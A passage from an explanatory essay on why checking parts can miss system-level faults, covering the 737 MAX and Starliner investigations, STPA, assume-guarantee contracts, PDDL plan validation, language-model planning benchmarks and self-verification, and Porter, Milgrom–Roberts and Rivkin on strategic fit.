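After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, it has to check the parts that change and the parts that the change affects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked for separate changes. But the rule did not cover the angle sensors, because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, even though MCAS depended on them.

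Boeing described MCAS in pieces across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous model. Nobody prepared a safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups received the information in fragments. The FAA had also delegated approval of some MCAS safety documents to a Boeing unit that certifies aircraft on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45.

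The safety analysis was also out of date, because it covered a version of MCAS that worked only at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The review team found no documented safety analysis of this extended version, or of the later one that the FAA certified. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to revise the analysis.

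Another Boeing analysis looked at combinations of failures. For the angle sensors, it considered the worst case, in which one stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not redo the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS changed what a single false reading could do, which an analysis of the worst case could not reveal.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a fault. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. In eight seconds it would move the stabilizer about 2.2 degrees. Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one because it assumed pilots would undo each in turn. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four seconds. In a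 NASA study, airline pilots had taken substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

A false angle reading also sets off other warnings, which compete for the pilots' attention. No one tested how ordinary crews handled a false reading and all its warnings while MCAS was active.

The 737 MAX is only partly a case of sound components combining badly, because a sensor seems to have failed and the reviewers questioned whether the aircraft complied with several rules. But they also warned that, as systems grow more complex, an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

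### Starliner's mission in segments

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station and first sent it into orbit, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. In findings published in February 2020, NASA and Boeing reported that the capsule had copied its mission time from the Atlas V rocket about 11 hours before launch, which was far too early. After leaving the rocket, the capsule followed the wrong part of its flight plan. It missed the engine burn that should have put it on course and used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. It landed two days later.

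While Starliner was in orbit, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second error. Before the crew module returns to Earth, it separates from the service module, which fires its thrusters to move away. The service module needs one map of its thrusters while the two are joined and a different one afterwards, but the software used the first map for both, so the modules could have collided. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before landing.

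John Mulholland, who managed the program at Boeing, later explained how testing had missed both errors. The company had divided the mission into segments and tested each one separately, because a continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. A joint test with the rocket's manufacturer ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. If the test had continued to the first engine burn, about half an hour into the mission, it would have exposed the wrong clock. Boeing tested the thruster commands on an emulator while the real controller was in use elsewhere, and the emulator did not have the correct map either.

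NASA and Boeing attributed both errors to design and coding mistakes that the tests should have detected, so here too at least some of the components were themselves flawed. In July 2020 NASA listed 80 recommendations, including a full test run before every flight with as much real hardware as possible.

### Leveson's view of accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses Mars Polar Lander as an example in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that break, but probably none broke on the lander. The sensors produced the signals that engineers had seen in tests, and the software met its written specification. Making either more reliable would not have helped, because a component can be reliable and still do the wrong thing.

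Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Controllers, which can be people or machines, give commands to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident occurs when those commands fail to keep it there. Each controller acts on a *process model*, which is its information about the current state of what it controls. The lander's process model showed that it had touched down while it was still in the air, and Starliner's showed the capsule at the wrong point in its mission.

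Her method for finding such problems in advance is called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe, using four standard questions. Finally, they look for situations that would lead to each unsafe command. The four questions might produce these answers for the lander and the 737 MAX:

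| How a command can be unsafe | Lander: "stop the engines" | MCAS: "move the nose down" |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't come when needed | The engines run on after landing and tip the lander over | The nose rises too far near a stall |
| It comes when it is unsafe | The engines stop above the ground | The nose drops in normal flight |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown | The nose drops only after the wings have stalled |
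| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single cut-off | The stabilizer keeps moving when the nose is already low |

The second row describes what probably happened in both cases. In the last step, analysts would ask why the software might stop the engines above the ground, and one obvious answer is a false contact signal. Because the control structure includes people, analysts would also ask why pilots might fail to counteract MCAS. One possible reason is that pilots did not know about it, because Boeing had removed its description from the draft operating manual.

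Such a table is easy to fill in after the accidents, but evidence that STPA finds more than other methods beforehand is mixed. Leveson cites a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, in which teams applied several methods to a system from a nuclear plant. Only STPA found a scenario that had occurred at the plant and that the analysts had not been told about. But Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA to a collision-avoidance system for cars, along with an older method for working out how each component can fail, and found that the two identified similar hazards.

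Finding the hazard may also not be enough. Shortly before the landing on Mars, a team of more than 50 senior specialists listed ways the descent could fail, including a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin then described how it had designed and tested the software, which left the specialists with no concerns. They based their assessment on design documents, the test program and interviews, according to JPL, but none of these showed what the code would actually do.

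### Contracts between components

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a formal way to compare what components expect of each other. Each component gets a *contract* with two parts, an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G that it will keep whenever A is true. If component 1 supplies something to component 2, the connection is sound when

G1 ⟹ A2,

which means that whatever component 1 guarantees is enough for component 2. An engineer can check this without reading the code of either. As with the dates that certify a timeline, small checks then establish something about the whole.

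A simplified version of Cloudflare's system, with exactly 60 features, could have these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Nothing | Lists each of the 60 features exactly once |
| File generator | The list contains each feature exactly once | The file has 60 entries |
| Bot module | The file has at most 200 entries | Every request gets a score |

Before the permission change, both connections are sound, so every request gets a score. After it, the database guarantees only that each feature appears *at least* once. That is not enough for the file generator, so the first connection fails the check before anyone runs the program. The database engineers don't need to know about the limit of 200 elsewhere.

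Contracts need more care when components depend on each other in a circle. Suppose two managers each promise to sign an agreement once the other has signed. Both can keep this promise forever without signing anything. A promise to avoid something is safer. Suppose two boilers start below a pressure limit, and each stays below it as long as the other has done so up to that moment. Then neither can be the first to exceed the limit.

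The method's main limit is that someone has to think of the assumption. The lander's software relied on the sensors giving no false signals once it began reading them, but its designers did not know about the false signals and never wrote this assumption down. The engineers who tested the legs had seen the signals but may not have known how the software used the readings. Contracts from both sides would have exposed the mismatch, but to write the right ones, each side needed knowledge it lacked.

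Boeing wrote down its assumption about pilots, but the assumption still proved wrong. No other component could guarantee it, because it concerned how people behave, and only trials with pilots could test that. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also criticized how Boeing tracked its assumptions. The company recorded them on sheets separate from the requirements, with no obvious way to ensure they stayed valid as the design developed.

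### Was the missing test obvious?

Each of these accounts includes a test that would probably have exposed the fault, and that test seems obvious to anyone who knows the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. After Mars Polar Lander was lost, JPL reviewed the project's verification of 44 spacecraft functions and found it inadequate for 14. Only one of the 14 was the touchdown sensing that probably destroyed the lander. The project had about half the budget of the previous Mars lander, and a manager with money for two more tests would not have known which two to choose.

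The defense that a missing test is obvious only in hindsight is weaker when people had already decided the test was worth doing. The lander's engineers had chosen to test unfolding the legs with the software running, and needed only to repeat that test after correcting the wiring. Boeing had chosen to follow an industry guideline that, according to the review, should have led it to assess MCAS as a complete function.

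A second objection is that end-to-end tests, which run a whole system from start to finish, can cover only a tiny share of the situations that could arise. If 30 conditions can each be on or off, there are about 1.07 billion combinations (2³⁰). The lander's descent took about five and a half minutes, so simulating every combination in real time, one after another, would take over 11,000 years. Well-chosen tests can still cover a lot, since eight runs are enough to include every on/off combination of any two of the 30 conditions. In the systems that Richard Kuhn and colleagues studied in 2004, no known failure needed more than six conditions to occur together. But the tester still has to think of the right conditions to include, just as the writer of a contract has to think of the right assumption.

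Test coverage matters less when a fault appears in ordinary operation. Most tests of the lander's legs produced false signals long enough to stop the engines. Starliner's clock would probably have been wrong in any realistic run, and every updated part of Cloudflare's database produced a bad file. One realistic run might have revealed the fault in each case. However, normal flights with working sensors would not have revealed the fault in the 737 MAX. Finding it required introducing a false reading on purpose and watching how the whole aircraft and its crew responded.

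Even a test that runs from start to finish can miss an error if the testers' own actions keep it from appearing. The lander's software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no commands arrived for a set time. After landing, however, the software started this countdown only once it had received a command, so it would not have replaced a receiver that failed during the descent. Several tests ran through the landing and beyond, but in each one the testers sent commands after touchdown to set up the receiver fault, and those commands started the countdown. JPL found the error only after the mission was lost.

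Four well-known failures also can't show how often checking the parts is enough, because projects that succeed that way are rarely investigated. The review of the 737 MAX credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in aviation's safety record, which at the time was an average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. But Thomas Young, who led a wider review of NASA's Mars missions, pointed out that one mistake can ruin a space mission even if thousands of functions work perfectly, SpaceNews reported.

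How much a team should test the whole system depends partly on whether the team can recover from a failure. Cloudflare restored an old copy of its file and had most traffic flowing again about three hours after the first errors, but Mars Polar Lander had only one chance to land.

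## Can the overall constraints of a plan be verified?

A team that gets only one try, like Mars Polar Lander's, has to find the faults in its plan beforehand. If someone has written the plan's steps, their effects and the goal in a formal language, a program can sometimes work through the plan from start to finish with little computation and report whether it reaches the goal. This checks the plan as a whole, since no single step reaches the goal alone. Plans in ordinary language and constraints that nobody has stated are harder to verify.

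### Checking a plan and finding one

Researchers usually write formal planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A problem lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Every action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it changes. For example, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a route connects the two cities. Afterwards, the truck is in London.

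A *plan validator* goes through the actions in order, checking each action's preconditions against the current facts and then updating those facts. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met. A plan of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 rounds of checking and updating. Finding the plan can take far longer, because a choice of ten actions at every step allows 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps.

The best-known plan validator is VAL. Howey and Long explain in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (2003) that it became possible once an international planning competition had defined exactly what its planning language meant, and therefore what counts as a valid plan. Critics have not agreed on a similar definition for the arc of a novel.

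VAL's list of current facts resembles the chapter-by-chapter record NSTAgent keeps of a story's state. But NSTAgent could copy its own mistake into that record, whereas VAL works out every entry from the definitions of the actions. VAL may still contain errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that shortcuts for speed in its code make it hard to tell whether the program follows the rules of PDDL exactly.

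### Five days at 320 euros

Suppose a traveller has 1,500 euros for a five-day trip and wants to spend at most 350 on any one day. An itinerary costs 320 a day. Five judges who each check one day will all pass their day, but the whole trip costs 1,600, which is 100 over budget.

Lowering the daily cap to 300 would guarantee the total, since five days at 300 come to 1,500. But it would also reject a trip with four days at 250 and one at 350, which respects the traveller's own daily limit and costs only 1,350. A rule for single days that is strict enough to protect the budget therefore forbids some good trips. A running total avoids this. A validator can treat the money spent so far as one of the current facts and make the budget part of the goal. (If two people disagree about the total, a few questions about subtotals can lead a judge to the wrong figure.)

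### Three blocks and two subgoals

The Sussman anomaly, a puzzle, shows how two sound plans can fail when combined, even without a shared budget. Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A robot arm moves one block at a time, and it can't lift a block or put anything on it if another block is on top.

Two planners take one subgoal each. The first plans to move C to the table and then A onto B. The second plans to move B onto C. Each plan is valid from the starting position. But if the arm carries out the first plan, A is on B, so the arm can't lift B. If it starts with the second plan, B is on C, so it can't lift C to free A. Whichever subgoal the arm achieves first, it has to undo that work to achieve the other.

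The solution puts the second planner's only step between the two steps of the first:

| Step | Preconditions | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table |
| Move C to the table | Nothing on C | All three on the table |
| Move B onto C | Nothing on B or C | B on C; A and C on the table |
| Move A onto B | Nothing on A or B | A on B, B on C |

A validator confirms this plan by checking five preconditions and the two parts of the goal. It would also detect that the joined plans fail at the first impossible move.

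### Language models against specialized planners

Language models used to be poor at such puzzles. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported that only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that the best models are no longer poor at them. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and used VAL to check every plan. In a second version of the tasks, they replaced all meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a specialized planning program.

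| Planner | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best specialized planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized four of the domains, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, even under random names. That doesn't seem to explain its score, because it lost a net seven tasks in those four domains and the same number in the other four.

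The comparison is limited because the specialized planners had 30 minutes per task and used far less computing power than the models. They also stayed well ahead in some domains. In one about coordinating planetary rovers, the best specialized planner solved 34 of 45 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. A model's plan is also not guaranteed to be valid. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, and few people would trust it without a validator.

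Any valid plan counted as a solution, however long. A valid plan shows that the goal is reachable, but proving that it is the shortest possible plan is much harder, because a checker has to rule out every shorter one.

### TravelPlanner's three kinds of constraint

Travellers don't write their requests in PDDL. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, tested whether language models could plan trips of three to seven days from requests in ordinary English, using a database of nearly four million flights, hotels and other records. The 1,225 requests involve three kinds of constraint:

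- *Environment constraints* come from the database. For example, there may be no flight between two cities.
- *Commonsense constraints* are eight rules that the traveller doesn't state, such as having somewhere to sleep every night, not repeating a restaurant, and staying as many nights as a host requires.
- *Hard constraints* are the traveller's stated wishes, such as a budget or no flights.

Xie and colleagues scored the commonsense and hard constraints in two ways. The *micro* pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans met. The *macro* pass rate is the share of plans that met every constraint of that kind. When GPT-4-Turbo was given all the necessary information, its plans met 80.6 percent of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2 percent of the plans met all eight. For hard constraints, the two rates were 44.3 and 23.1 percent. Only 4.4 percent of the plans met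 all the constraints, and that fell to 0.6 percent when GPT-4-Turbo had to look up the information itself.

Xie and colleagues concluded that the agents failed to consider the constraints together. The gap between the two rates doesn't prove that, because small chances of error add up. If GPT-4-Turbo's errors on the eight commonsense rules were independent, multiplying its pass rates shows that it would satisfy all of them in 8 to 14 percent of plans, depending on the difficulty of the request. It actually did so in 15.2 percent, which is slightly better.

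The rates for particular constraints are better evidence. GPT-4-Turbo met the budget and minimum-stay constraints, which both depend on more than one day of the trip, only 25 to 37 percent of the time. But it also met room rules, such as a ban on smoking, in only 32 percent of the medium requests, even though a planner can check those rules from a single booking.

These scores are from early 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems now score far higher on TravelPlanner if they pass the constraints to a *solver*, a program that searches for a solution satisfying all of them. But satisfying more of the individual constraints doesn't always produce more correct plans. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) describes a method that raised every pass rate for commonsense and hard constraints but left the share of fully correct plans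 unchanged.

### When the cheapest items make a dearer cart

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built around the difference between local and global constraints. A local constraint might be that a hotel must have a washing machine. Global constraints cover the whole plan: activities must not overlap, there must be time to get from one to the next, and the total cost must stay within the budget. Agents had to write travel schedules to the minute or fill a shopping cart at the lowest total price.

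Because of coupons, an agent in the shopping tasks has to consider the whole cart rather than each item separately. Suppose the cheapest shoes cost 60 and the cheapest shirt costs 35, for a total of 95, and a coupon takes 20 off any order of 100 or more. Choosing a shirt that costs 45 raises the total to 105, which the coupon reduces to 85. An agent that picks the cheapest version of each item therefore pays 10 too much. Checking that a cart fits a budget only requires adding up the order, but proving that it is the cheapest requires ruling out every alternative. Zhang and colleagues avoided that work by building each task to have exactly one best solution, which they knew in advance.

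| Model | Travel: average score | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: right products | Shopping: exact cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 85.8 | 35.0% | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 75.1 | 22.7% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 72.3 | 18.9% | 80.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.8 | 0.7% | 78.0% | 45.8% |

Accumulated errors explain part of this gap too, since every travel plan must pass 21 commonsense checks. But Zhang and colleagues also sorted the errors in 140 failures by Claude Opus 4.5, and the most common type was global errors, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of coupons. There were 101 of these in 80 failed trips and 52 in 60 failed carts. Violations of local constraints that the agent had to discover for itself, such as booking a flight for four people when only two seats are left, numbered 86 in the trips and 21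 in the carts.

The shopping figures are approximate because Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team that made the benchmark, corrected some wrong answers in the shopping part two months after publishing the benchmark.

### Needs the traveller never mentions

TREK, a benchmark that Qi and colleagues published in July 2026, has 533 trips that are possible and 267 that are not. An agent should refuse the impossible ones and give the right reason. The scoring doesn't use a language model. Each task has a human-checked reference answer that gets full marks, so a low score can't result from an impossible standard.

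GPT-5.6, the best of the 15 models tested, met every requirement in 46.2 percent of the possible trips. The median model did so in 6.6 percent, and the worst in none. GPT-5.6 failed mainly on needs the traveller had not spelled out. For example, a request might mention that a traveller is disabled without listing the facilities the hotel must have. GPT-5.6 met such needs in 46.3 percent of the tasks that included them, but it met each of the other requirements, such as budget and travel times, at least 86.7 percent of the time.

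So on this test the best model usually stays within the overall limits that TravelPlanner's early agents broke. But the travel data are synthetic, and other tests show less progress. *TravelEval* (2026) found that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o only slightly, and only on some measures.

### Can a model check its own plan?

A model that can plan might seem able to check plans as well, since checking is easier. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4. The model proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions an exact checker, which was VAL for the block puzzles, did the judging. The tasks included block puzzles, the same puzzles with disguised names, and graph colouring, in which no two linked points may have the same colour.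 These are the percentages of 100 tasks that GPT-4 solved:

| Setup | Blocks | Disguised blocks | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4 judges its own attempts | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| Exact checker says only "wrong" | 60 | 10 | 38 |
| Exact checker names the first error | 87 | 8 | 37 |
| Same question up to 25 times, exact checker picks | 72 | 14 | 44 |

GPT-4 did better on ordinary block-stacking problems when it judged its own work, but worse on the other two tasks, mostly because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test with disguised block-stacking problems, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. It also rejected nearly all the invalid ones, so its verdicts were right 80 percent of the time but almost useless for identifying valid plans. With ordinary problems, it accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans.

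Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback mattered little and that most of the gain came from having many guesses and an exact checker. Two of the three columns fit that conclusion, but the one for ordinary blocks does not. There, feedback naming the first error led to 87 percent, compared with 68 percent for repeating the question 15 times without feedback.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be much better at judging plans. Corrêa and colleagues measured how often models write valid plans, not how often they recognize invalid ones. Repeats of the self-checking experiment with newer models are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from DeepPlanning, where models did better when they reasoned at length before answering, and that reasoning may have included checking their own work. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents still lacked reliable ways to check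 a long plan for consistency and revise earlier decisions.

### Guess, test and return the errors

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed *LLM-Modulo*, a design in which a language model generates a candidate plan and separate programs, called critics, check it. One critic might check the budget and another the timetable. Their error reports go back to the model, which tries again until the plan passes every check or time runs out. For the five-day trip, the budget critic would report that the total is 100 euros too high, and the model might replace one hotel.

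Each critic checks the whole plan against one kind of constraint, so the checks are not local. Their verdicts can safely be combined because all the critics judge the same plan. In the cache example, the separate speed and security tests went wrong because the developers ran them on different configurations.

If the critics are exact, the design is *sound*, meaning that every plan it releases meets all the constraints they test. This holds however the model arrived at the plan, so even an untrusted model can propose plans. But the design is not *complete*, because it can't find a plan that the model never proposes. With 25 attempts at each disguised puzzle, GPT-4 solved 14 percent of them. If it had a 4 percent chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would have solved about 64 percent (1 − 0.96²⁵), so it must have had almost no chance of solving many of them.

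Newer results contradict the claim that language models can't plan by themselves, on which Kambhampati and colleagues based their design. There is still reason to use outside verifiers, since a model that solves 245 of 360 tasks fails at the other 115. Better models make the loop of proposing and checking plans more useful, because they propose a correct plan sooner.

### What stays unverified

A validator checks a plan only against the constraints it receives, so it can approve a plan that breaks the user's actual constraints. Suppose a couple writes that they have 1,500 euros for a trip, and a language model translates this as 1,500 each. The planner returns a trip that costs 2,800, and the validator correctly reports that the trip is within the limit of 3,000.

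*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some can help translate ordinary instructions into formal problems. Somebody still has to compare the translation with what the user meant, but this may be much less work than checking the plan, since ten constraints are quicker to read than a week's schedule. Translating the plan can also introduce errors. In TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning, a language model converts the agent's itinerary into a structured form before code checks it, so a misreading could fail a good plan or pass a bad one. TREK avoids this by requiring agents to submit a structured itinerary.

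Unstated constraints are harder to verify because there is no text to translate. To score them, Qi and colleagues had to decide beforehand which facilities each of 13 types of traveller needs, and such guesses can be wrong. Their first version also had nineteen rules about which types could not appear in the same request. They dropped these rules after finding thousands of places that suited both types in every supposedly incompatible pair, and they acknowledge that several of the rules reflected stereotypes about age or disability. An agent could instead ask the traveller, and *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) tests whether agents can draw out preferences in conversation. But a traveller may not think of a need until the trip has started.

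The descriptions of the actions may be wrong as well. An itinerary with eight minutes to change trains is valid if both trains run on time. Howey, Long and Fox, in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, add that when continuous processes interact, as when a rover drives while its battery charges, somebody has to model them before a validator can decide whether the plan works. A check can't account for a fact that nobody put into the model, such as the false signals from the lander's legs.

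Finally, a validator tests whether a plan reaches its goal, but not whether the goal is sensible. For example, it will accept a trip to a cancelled conference if the trip meets the budget and schedule. A traveller can usually spot such a mistake easily, but it is harder to spot in the strategy of a company or a country, because its leaders may dispute the goals and its rivals may change their plans in response.

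## How do organizations judge whether a long-term strategy holds together?

Managers judging a company's long-term strategy have to guess how customers and rivals will respond. A plan validator can total the cost of a trip from ticket prices, but nobody can give managers similar figures for the next ten years. They also have to judge choices that depend on each other, and a choice that looks bad in one department's accounts may be right for the company.

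### Fit among activities

Porter (1996), in *What Is Strategy?*, argues that a good strategy depends on *fit*, or how a company's activities support each other. His main example is Southwest Airlines, which at the time served no meals, assigned no seats and transferred no baggage to other airlines. These omissions helped it turn planes around at the gate in 15 minutes, so its planes spent more of the day in the air and it could offer frequent, cheap flights. Someone who reviewed only the catering would have missed these benefits and judged the service poor.

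Porter distinguishes three kinds of fit. The simplest is *consistency* between each activity and the overall strategy. The investment company Vanguard competes on low cost, so it limits advertising and ties bonuses to cost savings. In the second kind, activities *reinforce* each other, as when Neutrogena supplied its soap to luxury hotels and guests later bought it at the drugstore. The third kind is *optimization of effort*. The Gap, a clothing chain, restocked its shops almost daily from three warehouses, so the shops needed little stock of their own. Someone who knows the strategy can check consistency one activity at a time, much as a copy editor compares each chapter with a story bible. The other two kinds depend on how activities affect each other.

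Continental Airlines tried to copy Southwest on some routes with a service called Continental Lite. The service dropped meals and first class and lowered fares, but kept assigned seats, baggage transfers and travel agents because the rest of the airline used them. Baggage transfers and congested hubs delayed its planes. Continental couldn't afford to pay travel agents their normal commissions on cheap tickets, so it cut commissions on all its flights, which angered the agents. The airline lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

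Porter adds a calculation to show why fit protects a company from imitators. If a rival has a 90 percent chance of matching any one activity, it has an 81 percent chance of matching two and a 66 percent chance of matching four. The chance of matching all 18 activities on his map of Southwest would be 15 percent (0.9¹⁸). The calculation treats the activities as independent, which is strange because Porter's argument is about how they interact.

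His evidence consists of companies whose results he already knew, so it can't show how often coherent strategies fail. He names the retailer Toys R Us as a winner that had built the best system of activities in its market, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

Porter also describes how a strategy can lose its fit through small steps that each seem sensible, much as an architecture erodes. Maytag, for example, built its success on durable washing machines and dryers, then added refrigerators, cookers and several other brands. Its sales rose from $684 million in 1985 to a peak of $3.4 billion in 1994. Its return on sales had been 8 to 12 percent in the 1970s and 1980s, but averaged less than 1 percent from 1989 to 1995.

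To find such problems, Porter recommends drawing a map of the company's activities and asking the people responsible for each one how the others help or hinder it. Each person knows only part of the company, but the map combines their answers.

### Two changes that each lose money

Milgrom and Roberts (1995), in *Complementarities and Fit*, applied an economic idea to the same subject. Two choices are *complementary* if doing more of one increases the return from doing more of the other. For example, a factory might consider buying flexible machines while the sales department considers offering many more models. The company's yearly profit, in millions, depends on both decisions:

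| | Few models | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 100 (now) | 96 |
| Flexible machines | 95 | 115 |

Flexible machines are expensive and bring little benefit if a company keeps making the same few models, while offering many models with the old machines wastes time on resetting them. Suppose profit is 100 now and would be 95 with only the new machines, 96 with only the extra models, and 115 with both. If the factory and the sales department each review their own proposal alone, both will reject it based on correct figures, and the company will miss a gain of 15. Adding the separate losses of 5 and 4 would predict a profit of 91 from making both changes, which is 24 too low.

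The factory should buy the machines if the chance that the sales department will go ahead is above 5/24, or about 21 percent. If p is that chance, buying the machines gives an expected profit of 95(1 − p) + 115p, and keeping the old ones gives 100(1 − p) + 96p. So the factory could reach the right decision alone if it knew about the sales department's proposal and took it seriously.

Reviewers who assess each project separately can also make the opposite mistake and approve two projects that would each raise profit alone but lower it together, because both need the same engineers.

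According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change*, Milgrom and Roberts showed mathematically that interactions can make it impossible to introduce a complex new system in a fully decentralized way. *A Review of the Empirical Literature on Complementarities in Organizations* adds that complementarity can also hinder change, because changing one element may require changing many others.

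In 1997, Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi found evidence of complementarity when they compared 36 similar steel production lines. Lines that combined incentive pay, teamwork, flexible jobs, training and job security were substantially more productive than traditional ones, while adopting a single practice made little or no difference. However, the managers had chosen their own practices, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

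### When every single change makes things worse

In the factory example, someone can write down all four combinations and pick the best. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) models strategies with many interacting choices and proves that finding the best combination becomes intractable as complexity grows. Companies that keep making small improvements soon get stuck on a *local peak*, a combination that no single change can improve. The factory is on a local peak now, although making both changes would be better.

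Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007), in *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, used a model of the same kind to measure how often this happens. A company makes N yes-or-no choices, and each makes a contribution between 0 and 1. That contribution depends on the choice itself and on K others. The computer draws a random value for every combination of these K + 1 choices, and the company's payoff is the average:

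payoff = (C1 + C2 + … + CN) ÷ N.

The simulated company starts at a random combination, tries one change at a time and keeps those that raise its payoff. It stops when no single change helps. With 12 choices there are 4,096 combinations, and the results depend heavily on how the choices interact:

| How the 12 choices interact | Average number of local peaks | Companies that reach the best combination |
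|---|---|---|
| Each depends on 2 others, picked at random | 10.7 | 29.4% |
| Each depends on 4 others, picked at random | 39.7 | 12.0% |
| As many links as in the first row, but a few choices influence all the others | 3.4 | 56.4% |
| As many links as in the first row, but a few choices depend on all the others | 129.0 | 3.3% |

If every choice depends on all the others, changing any one of them gives a new random payoff. A combination is a local peak if its payoff is higher than those of its 12 neighbours, the combinations that differ from it by one choice. The chance of this is 1 in 13, so about 315 of the 4,096 combinations should be local peaks, which matches the simulation.

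The third row shows when a company can judge a strategy by its parts. Once it has settled two or three central choices together, it can decide the others separately. If the choices instead form four groups of three, and no group affects another, four departments can each compare the eight combinations in their own group. Together they find the best overall strategy with 32 comparisons instead of 4,096.

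Companies in the model often got stuck, but this didn't lower their payoffs much. Companies that could also change two choices at once ended up with payoffs that were higher by 3.2 percent of the best possible payoff in the first row's pattern and 6.8 percent in the last row's. Each payoff is an average of 12 random contributions, which tends not to vary much, so the model may understate the losses from a mistake like Continental Lite.

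Rivkin and Siggelkow also compared two ways of organizing the search. In the first, two managers each controlled half the choices and adopted whatever was best for their own half. In the second, each manager sent their preferred change to a chief executive, who adopted the combination of proposals that was best for the whole company. When each choice depended on two others at random, the chief executive's review scored 0.007 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last row's pattern, the separate managers scored 0.032 higher.

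Having the chief executive judge the whole company therefore led to worse results in some conditions, because the chief executive rejected any change that lowered the payoff, even temporarily. The managers sometimes made changes that harmed the other half of the company, which moved the company off a poor local peak and let it find a better one. The chief executive also saw only what the managers proposed. In the factory example, neither department would propose its change, so a chief executive who waited for proposals would never consider the combination worth 115.

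### Why results teach slowly

A company can't easily learn from experience whether its strategy is sound, because one strategy gives very few results. Porter says a strategic position should last a decade or more. The management scholar Richard Rumelt warns in *Strategy Evaluation* (2014), an online text of an essay, that by the time a threat shows up in operating results, it may be too late to respond.

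Luck makes the results harder to interpret. If good strategies succeed 60 percent of the time and poor ones 40 percent, an observer would need about 65 independent results to tell with 95 percent reliability which kind a company uses. At one result every five years, that would take 325 years.

The company also never sees the results of the strategy it didn't choose. If the factory buys flexible machines and the sales department keeps the old product range, profit falls from 100 to 95. The managers may conclude that they shouldn't have bought the machines, when their mistake was not changing the product range as well.

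Knowing the result can change how people judge coherence. In an experiment published in 1975, Barry Staw had small groups do a financial task and then told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. Members told that their group had done well described it as more cohesive and better at communicating. Stories about coherent companies that prospered may contain the same bias, which is one reason to judge a strategy before its results are known.

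### Rumelt's four tests

Rumelt doesn't think anyone can prove that a strategy will work, but he thinks people can find serious flaws in one by asking whether it passes four tests:

- *Consistency*: its goals and policies don't conflict with each other.
- *Consonance*: it suits the company's surroundings and the way they are changing.
- *Advantage*: it gives the company an edge that rivals can't easily copy.
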